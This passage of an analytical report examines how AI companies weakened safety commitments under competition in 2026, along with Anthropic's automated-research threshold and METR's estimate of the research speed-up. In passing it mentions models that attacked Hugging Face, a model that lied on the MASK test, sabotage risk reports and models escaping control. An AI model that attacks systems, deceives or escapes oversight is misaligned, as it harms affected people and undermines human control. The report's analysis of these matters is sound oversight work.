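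However, a faster company may also have a larger lead. Suppose company A is 12 weeks ahead of company B when it builds a model that doubles its pace, and B builds a similar model 12 weeks later. In those 12 weeks, A makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 weeks at the old pace, while B makes 12 weeks' worth, so A's lead grows to 24 weeks, measured at the old pace. If A then pauses for six weeks while B works at double speed, B catches up by 12 weeks. A loses half its lead, the same share it would have lost in a six-week pause before either company sped up.

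If both companies instead speed up on the same day, A's lead is still only 12 weeks of old-pace progress, and a six-week pause uses up all of it. They could speed up together if A sold its research model to the public and B used it, if B stole the model, or if both companies made the same advance independently. Anthropic and OpenAI may be close to this situation, since in September 2026 they published broadly similar accounts of how much research their agents were doing.

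Keeping the best research model inside the company therefore has a mixed effect on safety. Rivals cannot use the model to catch up, so the company can pause with less risk of losing its lead. But outsiders also have less opportunity to examine the model, and nothing forces the company to use its lead to work on safety.

Each pause also uses up some of a company's lead. A company 12 weeks ahead can pause for six weeks only twice before it loses the lead, unless it gains ground in between. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June. Even if that decision was right, it left Anthropic less time for another delay.

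Faster research can also increase the benefits of a pause. If agents double the speed of both safety and capability research, six weeks of safety research produce what used to take 12. thezvi quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless but changed his mind after seeing how much agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks six extra months might decide how things turn out. How much a pause achieves depends on whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research, and on whether the company moves its people and computing power to safety work. A company that leaves its computers idle for six weeks gives up just as much capability research but gets much less safety research done.

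### When exceptions become normal

A company can also lose a safety rule by making a series of exceptions that each seem reasonable at the time. The best-known study of this process is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

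In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers and managers came to accept damage to these rings, even though the design did not allow for any. When a booster from the second shuttle flight came back with an eroded ring in 1981, engineers ran tests and concluded that a ring could survive considerably more erosion. They began to treat erosion within that margin as an acceptable risk. Further damage followed, and each time they could point to earlier flights that had landed safely.

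After a particularly bad case in 1985, NASA made the problem a formal reason not to launch, but waived that restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's last. The night before that launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because of the cold. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people mostly followed the official procedures, and in doing so gradually changed their idea of what was normal. She rejected the simpler explanation that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

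Something similar could happen to a rule about testing AI models. If a team skips a long test because a new model closely resembles the last one, and nothing goes wrong, the next team has a precedent for skipping it on a model that is slightly less similar. A company that makes one exception per model would accumulate ten precedents in five years at two models a year, but in only one year at ten models a year.

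Ten uneventful exceptions are weak evidence that the test is unnecessary, even if they feel convincing. If each exception carried a 5% chance of a serious accident, the company would still have about a 60% chance of getting through all ten without one. Even this weak evidence depends on staff noticing any accident that happens. NASA could see the damaged rings on the boosters it recovered, but a flaw that one AI model passes on to the next may leave no obvious trace.

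AI companies have one big advantage over NASA, which could not repeat an old flight in colder weather to see what would have happened. A company can keep its old models and later run the tests it skipped. With agents doing most of the work, it could do this for a random sample of exceptions every month and stop granting them if the results were bad. It could also limit each exception to a set number of models rather than months, so that exceptions did not pile up faster as research sped up. A serious accident may have a similar effect by reminding people why the rule existed. For example, OpenAI tightened its controls after its models attacked Hugging Face, though learning from a repeated test would be better.

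### Staff who can object or leave

A safety rule is more likely to survive if the people doing the research insist on it. They can object, refuse to work on a project, or leave, and companies have reason to listen because good AI researchers are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers drove pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

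Automation could weaken this power. If agents can do a researcher's work, the company loses little when the researcher leaves. But automation may strengthen it for a while. Suppose 20 people direct agents that do the work of 400 people. If five of the 20 leave, the company loses a quarter of the people who choose the experiments and approve the results. People still made the main research decisions at OpenAI in September, so researchers there may have more power than before. They would lose it if agents learned to make those decisions too.

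The clearest public sign of staff concern is "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of several AI companies published on 28 July 2026. They warned that automated research could speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list from 28 July, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200.

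According to a count that thezvi reproduced, based on the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, whose opinions carry much more weight than their number suggests.

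The letter is weaker evidence of staff power than it looks, because management did not resist it. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter also says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and signatories who believe this may not use their power to make their own employer stop.

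Curi gives better evidence that staff can change what a company does. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Both accounts may be true, but these examples are about politics and do not show that researchers could stop the company from using a model that had failed a safety review.

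There are limits to how much dissent companies will accept. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says that they had followed the company's working norms and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about the conduct. But if employees no longer know which contacts with outside experts are allowed, some will avoid useful ones, whatever the reason for the firings. The three asked OpenAI to set out clear rules, which would help even if the firings were justified.

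Staff continued to raise concerns after the firings. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources, reported on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, and employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, while Anthropic pointed to a delay in training a recent model. The companies may have taken these steps partly because of pressure from staff, but management could also have had its own reasons.

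Researchers also have influence when companies recruit them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei, who says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Amodei writes that once a few had done so, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that some candidates mention safety only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Even so, rivals would face pressure as long as they wanted to hire the same people. That pressure would fade if companies needed fewer recruits, and entry-level technical hiring at Anthropic is already slowing.

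Employees can also influence a company through what they know. Even those it could easily replace could give lawmakers important evidence. After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But employees can only report problems they have seen, and as agents take over more of the research, fewer people will be close enough to the work to notice them.

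## Have companies weakened their commitments under competition so far?

Companies have weakened several of their safety commitments, often partly because of competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now let themselves relax some safeguards when a competitor is less careful, and xAI has made several firm promises optional. In the other direction, Anthropic now publishes more about its risks, including those of some models that it keeps for itself.

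### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic built its first policy, in September 2023, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level is a set of safeguards that the company must have in place once its models reach a certain capability. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, includes stronger protection of model weights and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In the original policy, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could comply with the safety procedures for them.

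Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) always had an exception to its commitments, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, explains that Anthropic later made the exception much broader. From October 2024, the company could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

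Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and has turned several of its former obligations into recommendations for the industry.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic pauses if it cannot put the required safeguards in place, subject to the exception | No general promise to pause |
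| Theft of model weights by state hackers | Anthropic must protect its more capable future models against it | A recommendation to the industry; Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 security |
| Automated research | Once a model can do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Once a model can double the pace of AI progress, Anthropic pursues goals it has set itself; it recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" for safety |
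| Less careful competitors | Anthropic starts from strict safeguards and may lower them | Anthropic starts from weaker safeguards and adds stricter ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |

Anthropic also removed its lower threshold for automated research, so the company no longer has to make a case for safety when a model reaches that level. The threshold was full automation of a junior researcher's job. It might well have mattered in 2026, since Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research by August, although leading tasks under supervision falls short of full automation. Anthropic has since reworded the higher threshold.

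Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with its references to cyber operations, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to see these risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Within two months, Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities.

In return, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will grade itself on, including the "eyes on everything" logging plan. Risk reports explain how dangerous the company thinks its models are and why it decided to go ahead with them. They must also describe any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and the stricter ones it recommends to the industry. Anthropic had met two roadmap goals by April. It had launched a set of ambitious security projects and finished an internal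 report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the company has significantly redacted the report on it. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. The model would have to do everything that a large, leading research team does, or enormously speed up such a team's work, in a field where rapid progress might endanger international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic improved on this in version 3.2, in April, by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

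### Would a pause have helped less careful rivals?

The main defence of the rewrite is that a company pausing alone may let less careful developers take the lead, and may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had originally planned to add safeguards when a model reached a dangerous threshold, and hoped to use its test results to persuade other companies and governments to do the same. In its February announcement, it said the results had been too ambiguous for this. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave unclear results. Meanwhile,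 the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, for example, describes its highest security standard, SL5, as "currently not possible".

These are good reasons not to promise an unconditional pause, but Anthropic's promise was no longer unconditional. Since October 2024 it had been free to lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold first with weaker ones. thezvi points out that the new policy also lets Anthropic be the first to cross such a threshold, even if this adds a lot of risk. The worry about falling behind is weakest in that case. Version 3.0 partly deals with this by keeping stricter safeguards for when Anthropic has a clear lead, but Anthropic judges whether it has one, and its competitors' best models may be secret.

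Any company can also use the same argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each believe that they are more careful than the others, none of them will stop. Williams and Freund accepted that the collective problem is real, but said that a company that believes in it should campaign much harder for regulation, and they thought Anthropic did less than its own reasoning called for. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Anthropic did hold Mythos back for several months in 2026 without dropping out of the race, so a unilateral delay has been feasible at least once.

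### Did strict rules distort safety work?

Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal blog post. His argument is less about competitors than about the effect of strict rules inside the company. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If admitting that a model was dangerous would force the company to stop work for years, staff had a strong reason to interpret test results generously. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments under this pressure.

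He also thinks a company usually knows too little about the future to choose binding rules well. Staff may then spend time meeting a requirement that made sense two years ago instead of doing work that would reduce the risk more. He would rather set ambitious but achievable goals.

The record before 2026 supports only part of this. In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards although it was not sure that its model had reached the threshold, so the company was willing to err on the side of caution when the safeguards were manageable. The pressure Karnofsky describes would come from later thresholds, where compliance could mean a long pause. His prediction about these is plausible, and Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold fits it. But by then the declaration led mostly to plans and reports, so it placed little burden on the company.

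Anthropic could have reduced the pressure in other ways, such as letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, or keeping some demanding rules that it knew it could follow. Williams and Freund suggest setting a minimum staff or budget for the roadmap goals, and requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level.

Removing the consequences also removes some of the pressure on Anthropic to improve its safeguards. The company credits its old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, because it could not release certain models without them. The roadmap is supposed to create similar pressure, but the only penalty for missing a goal is embarrassment. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* he was concerned that the danger could rise gradually under the new policy without setting off an alarm, whereas under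 the old one a particular result would have done so.

### Had Anthropic made a promise?

Some critics were angrier about being misled than about the new rules. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. In one public exchange, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger rebuked a critic who doubted that the policy said when the company would pause. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated its conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

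Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so it did not break the rules on amendment. But a reader of the first version could reasonably have expected more than a statement of current intentions. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes in comments that thezvi reproduces that the early text and many employees' statements presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this showed poor judgment. He also agrees that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety.

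The critics have a strong case that Anthropic gave a false impression and benefited from it, but a much weaker case that it should have kept the promise, which most of them don't argue. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable, and thezvi thinks that admitting this in advance was better than quietly breaking the promise on the day of a release. But thezvi is bothered by the effect on later promises. Public anger was the main penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, and now that Anthropic has abandoned its best-known one, he thinks it should describe its plans as intentions.

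Williams and Freund came to a similar but more favourable conclusion. They first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They then considered the alternatives, which were to keep the promise and pause, or to keep it and use the exception. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding. They preferred an open change with more disclosure, though they noted that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework". They had also doubted from the beginning that the company would ever pause. If they were right, the old promise did less for safety than its wording suggested, and Anthropic gave up less by dropping it.

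### Copying a competitor's weaker safeguards

Anthropic's old exception was an early example of a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if competitors already pose a similar risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that six of the thirteen companies and laboratories with a safety framework in October 2025 referred to this idea, some only indirectly. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

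OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

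Meta's version is part of its definition of danger. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". On a literal reading, Meta might not have to treat a model as critical if another company had already built an equally dangerous one.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that one company's strict filters may not make the world much safer if a terrorist can already get help from another company's model. The argument is strongest for security, because a company gains little by guarding its own weights at great expense when anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model.

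Williams and colleagues show that for most other risks the total does not stay the same. Even for deliberate misuse, it stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both together. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company harms more people.

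The argument is weakest for models that might escape human control. If each such model has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, two of them at different companies have a combined chance of about 2%, and six have a chance of nearly 6%. The risks from automated research add up in the same way. When one company stops monitoring its research agents, a competitor's agents do not become safer. Each group works on its own training code and could pass a flaw on to a new line of models.

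Companies would also struggle to confirm that a competitor was less careful. Anthropic was uncertain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, even though it could run any test it liked. It would know far less about a rival's internal research model, whose safeguards might be secret too.

Small reductions in safeguards can also add up. If ten changes each raised the total risk by 5%, every company could call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk by 63%. OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than its competitor's, which limits how far it can weaken them in one step. But if that competitor has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could still weaken its own a great deal.

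### Weak frameworks and broken rules

Anthropic's rewrite attracted the most attention, partly because the company had promised the most. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

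Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%, the lowest score. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best commitments in the twelve documents would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying one another. The frameworks were especially weak on measures against loss of control, where the median score was 6%.

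These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. Stelling and colleagues did not check whether the companies kept their promises or whether the processes they described were any good. The scoring also involved judgment, and the team's organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The team scored the version of Anthropic's policy that preceded the February rewrite.

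The study is more useful for tracking changes. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In September, Google DeepMind made its automated-research threshold vaguer. The company had previously given doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but now refers only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal councils that oversaw its decisions. Neither company explained these changes clearly, whereas Anthropic published long explanations of its own changes. But Google DeepMind's revised framework contains the promise to review a safety case before large-scale internal use, one of the strongest current rules on automated research.

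The two research teams disagree about when Google DeepMind began to consider competitors. Williams and colleagues date this to February 2025, when the company wrote that adopting its safety protocols might depend on what others did. The company removed that line in September. Stelling and colleagues date the change to a September provision that lets the company weigh marginal risk relative to competitors when deciding on deployment. By either account, Google DeepMind gave itself more room to follow its competitors during 2025.

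Companies have also missed deadlines and possibly broken rules that were still in force. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Mistral and Zhipu, had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues did their study. xAI published its full version six months late. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such promises, describes several further cases:

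- xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified its cyber capability as High. Gallagher argues that this should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods.
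- Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode in the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but at first it pointed to those of the older model. It later said that it had done more tests, without publishing them at the time.

The xAI case is the clearest because the company set a numerical limit and exceeded it. The other two depend on how one reads the rules and on what the companies did in private. Gallagher's account is also a campaigner's. No independent body could settle these disputes before the models went on sale. The OpenAI and xAI cases resemble Norland's because both companies read a rule as not covering the model they wanted to release.

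### Relaxing rules because the evidence improved

A company may relax a safety rule for reasons other than pressure. The rules on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) are a useful comparison. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the possible danger. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued strict rules the following year.

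The NIH began to relax these rules at the end of 1978. By then, specialists had examined the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used and concluded that it was very unlikely to turn by accident into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists had also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to them, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. If the mice had fallen ill, the case for strict rules would have been stronger.

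Pressure played a part here too. Researchers disliked the delays and worried about competition from foreign laboratories and stricter laws at home. The historian Susan Wright has argued that these interests influenced how officials interpreted the evidence, and that officials applied findings about one strain too widely. Still, scientists had tested the danger directly before the NIH relaxed the rules, so the same can be asked of the AI companies.

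| Relaxation | Reason the company gave | New evidence that the danger was lower? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests every six months instead of three (2024) | Rushed tests are worse tests | No, but it had experience of a missed deadline | Mostly a better-designed rule |
| Anthropic widens its exception for competitors (2024) | Its own contribution to the risk would be small | No | Competition |
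| OpenAI adds a marginal-risk clause (2025) | Careless competitors limit what its safeguards can achieve | No | Competition |
| xAI makes firm promises optional (2025) | No clear reason | No | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind makes its automated-research threshold vaguer (2025) | No clear reason | No | Unclear |
| Anthropic drops its pause commitment (2026) | Competitors, politics, ambiguous tests and badly designed rules | No | Mostly competition, partly a badly designed rule |

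None of these changes followed evidence that the models had become less dangerous. Anthropic looked hardest for such evidence on biological weapons. The results were unclear, and it kept its ASL-3 protections, which is how the Asilomar approach should work.

AI companies will find it harder than the biologists did to justify relaxing their rules this way. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* stayed much the same from year to year, so one good experiment could justify a rule for a long time. Anthropic's biology studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. If automated research further shortens the time between models, evidence that a model is safe will go out of date even sooner.

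## What happened when Anthropic met its threshold for automated research?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met its threshold for automated research. The company has shown little public sign of changing its research as a result. By then, its policy mostly called for plans and reports at the threshold, and called for a delay only in some competitive situations. Anthropic also had a lot of freedom to decide when it had met the threshold, because the definition depends on a pace of progress that nobody can measure precisely.

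### How the definition changed

Every version of the policy since October 2024 has included some form of doubling, but Anthropic has changed what must double and what else counts. Dates for versions up to 3.3 come from Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | In force from | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
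| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | The same two abilities, now as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | No change |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | AI can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year"; Anthropic drops the entry-level threshold |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | The same doubling, but Anthropic specifies that it means progress in overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity |
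| 3.2 and 3.3 | 29 April and 26 May 2026 | No announced change |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |

"Effective scaling" in the older versions combines growth in computing power with improvements in the efficiency of algorithms. The 2024 policy put the average gain between early 2018 and early 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one would have been a gain of roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic's example in version 3.4 uses a ninefold gain a year, which makes two years of progress an 81-fold gain. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, so Anthropic may not have lowered the threshold, but the gain needed to meet it depends heavily on the earlier pace used for comparison.

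The 2024 policy also let Anthropic count both observed and projected progress. This mattered two years later, when the company based its decision partly on models it expected to build.

Anthropic described the change in version 3.1 as a clarification that did not significantly affect the substance. Readers had pointed out that doubling "the rate of progress" could mean doubling researchers' output or doubling the speed at which models improve. Researchers' productivity can double without doubling the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that with fixed computing power the company would need four times as much research labour to double its pace. Doubling every researcher's output would then make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

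The choice made a practical difference because Anthropic may already have met a threshold based on productivity by the middle of 2026. That July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated researchers' productivity from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. But in every economic model he tried, coding agents alone more than doubled productivity, which would be enough to meet such a threshold. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

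### The February report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet the entry-level threshold, which the company dropped two weeks later. It admitted that ruling out the threshold with confidence was becoming harder and required judgments that were "more subjective than we would like". Partly for this reason, Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

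Anthropic therefore removed the threshold just as it was struggling to show that its models fell short of it. The removal spared the company a difficult decision about whether its next models required an affirmative case. That struggle may not have been the reason for the removal, because the February rewrite changed most of the policy.

The new policy required risk reports. In the first, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised.

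METR mainly objected that the evidence, including the survey, did not adequately support the conclusion. METR had found in earlier research that people struggle to answer this kind of question accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR asked for a bigger sample, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give an earlier warning of faster progress.

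METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before it could do all of it. An argument that Opus 4.6 could not replace a research team did not rule this out. This objection turned out to matter more, because METR investigated in the autumn and concluded that people were directing the research and AI was making them much faster.

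METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it probably would have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. By the time of the review, METR had also tested the model itself, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research. This later evidence was good enough for a model that people had already been using for months, but it would not help in deciding whether to start using a new one.

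### The August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by a cybersecurity blogger at ai.rud.is, says the 186-page report covers February to July. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was noticeably less sure of that rating. Its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a good research model from a better one.

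Anthropic therefore had to rely more on estimates of its own speed. SiliconANGLE quotes the report's description of the threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not think the pace had doubled yet. Anthropic again said that it was less confident of this than before.

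The report described the company as it was on 15 July. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says a one-month delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its new power to request an outside review, and thinks it should next time.

METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway and published its findings on 5 November. It found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. After seeing a private version of the report and other internal data, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not give a more detailed estimate because of Anthropic's redactions, so outsiders cannot tell how large the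 understatement was.

Anthropic and METR disagreed only slightly about whether Anthropic had met the threshold. Anthropic thought it was probably still below but was becoming less confident, while METR thought it might be above. METR's criticism of the public report is more serious than this disagreement, because the report led readers without access to the private version to underestimate the speed.

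They also had to wait sixteen weeks for the correction, from 15 July until METR's review. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made about 30 weeks' worth of progress in that time, and it finished training at least two more models.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day, METR published a much larger study of Anthropic's research. METR worked on the study at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop progress from speeding up further.

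thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it had to work with. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. METR also conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. The full report was about 100 pages long, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

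The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. That is well above 1, so on this measure Anthropic has almost certainly sped up. But the interval includes 2, so the data don't show whether the pace has doubled. METR was even less certain overall and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

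Unreleased models made a big difference to the result. In September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR arrived at 1.9 after adding newer models that only Anthropic had. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that the trend had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. Three unreleased models are a small basis for such an important conclusion, though METR had a lot of other evidence it could not publish.

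METR's estimate was also lower when it included all developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, but outsiders cannot compare them fairly without knowing what those rivals have internally.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused Anthropic's speed-up. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, goes through the other possible causes METR considered. A wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

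That percentage is a judgment, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind it. But the public evidence supports the general picture that AI gives people a lot of help. Staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. CNA reports METR's view that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. METR gave little weight to the staff polls behind the 12-fold productivity figure.

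The estimate of 1.9 could be wrong in either direction. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on the rest of the work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If the normal pace was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the estimate falls to about 1.7. But METR's figure could understate the speed-up if Anthropic automates more research tasks and progress accelerates further.

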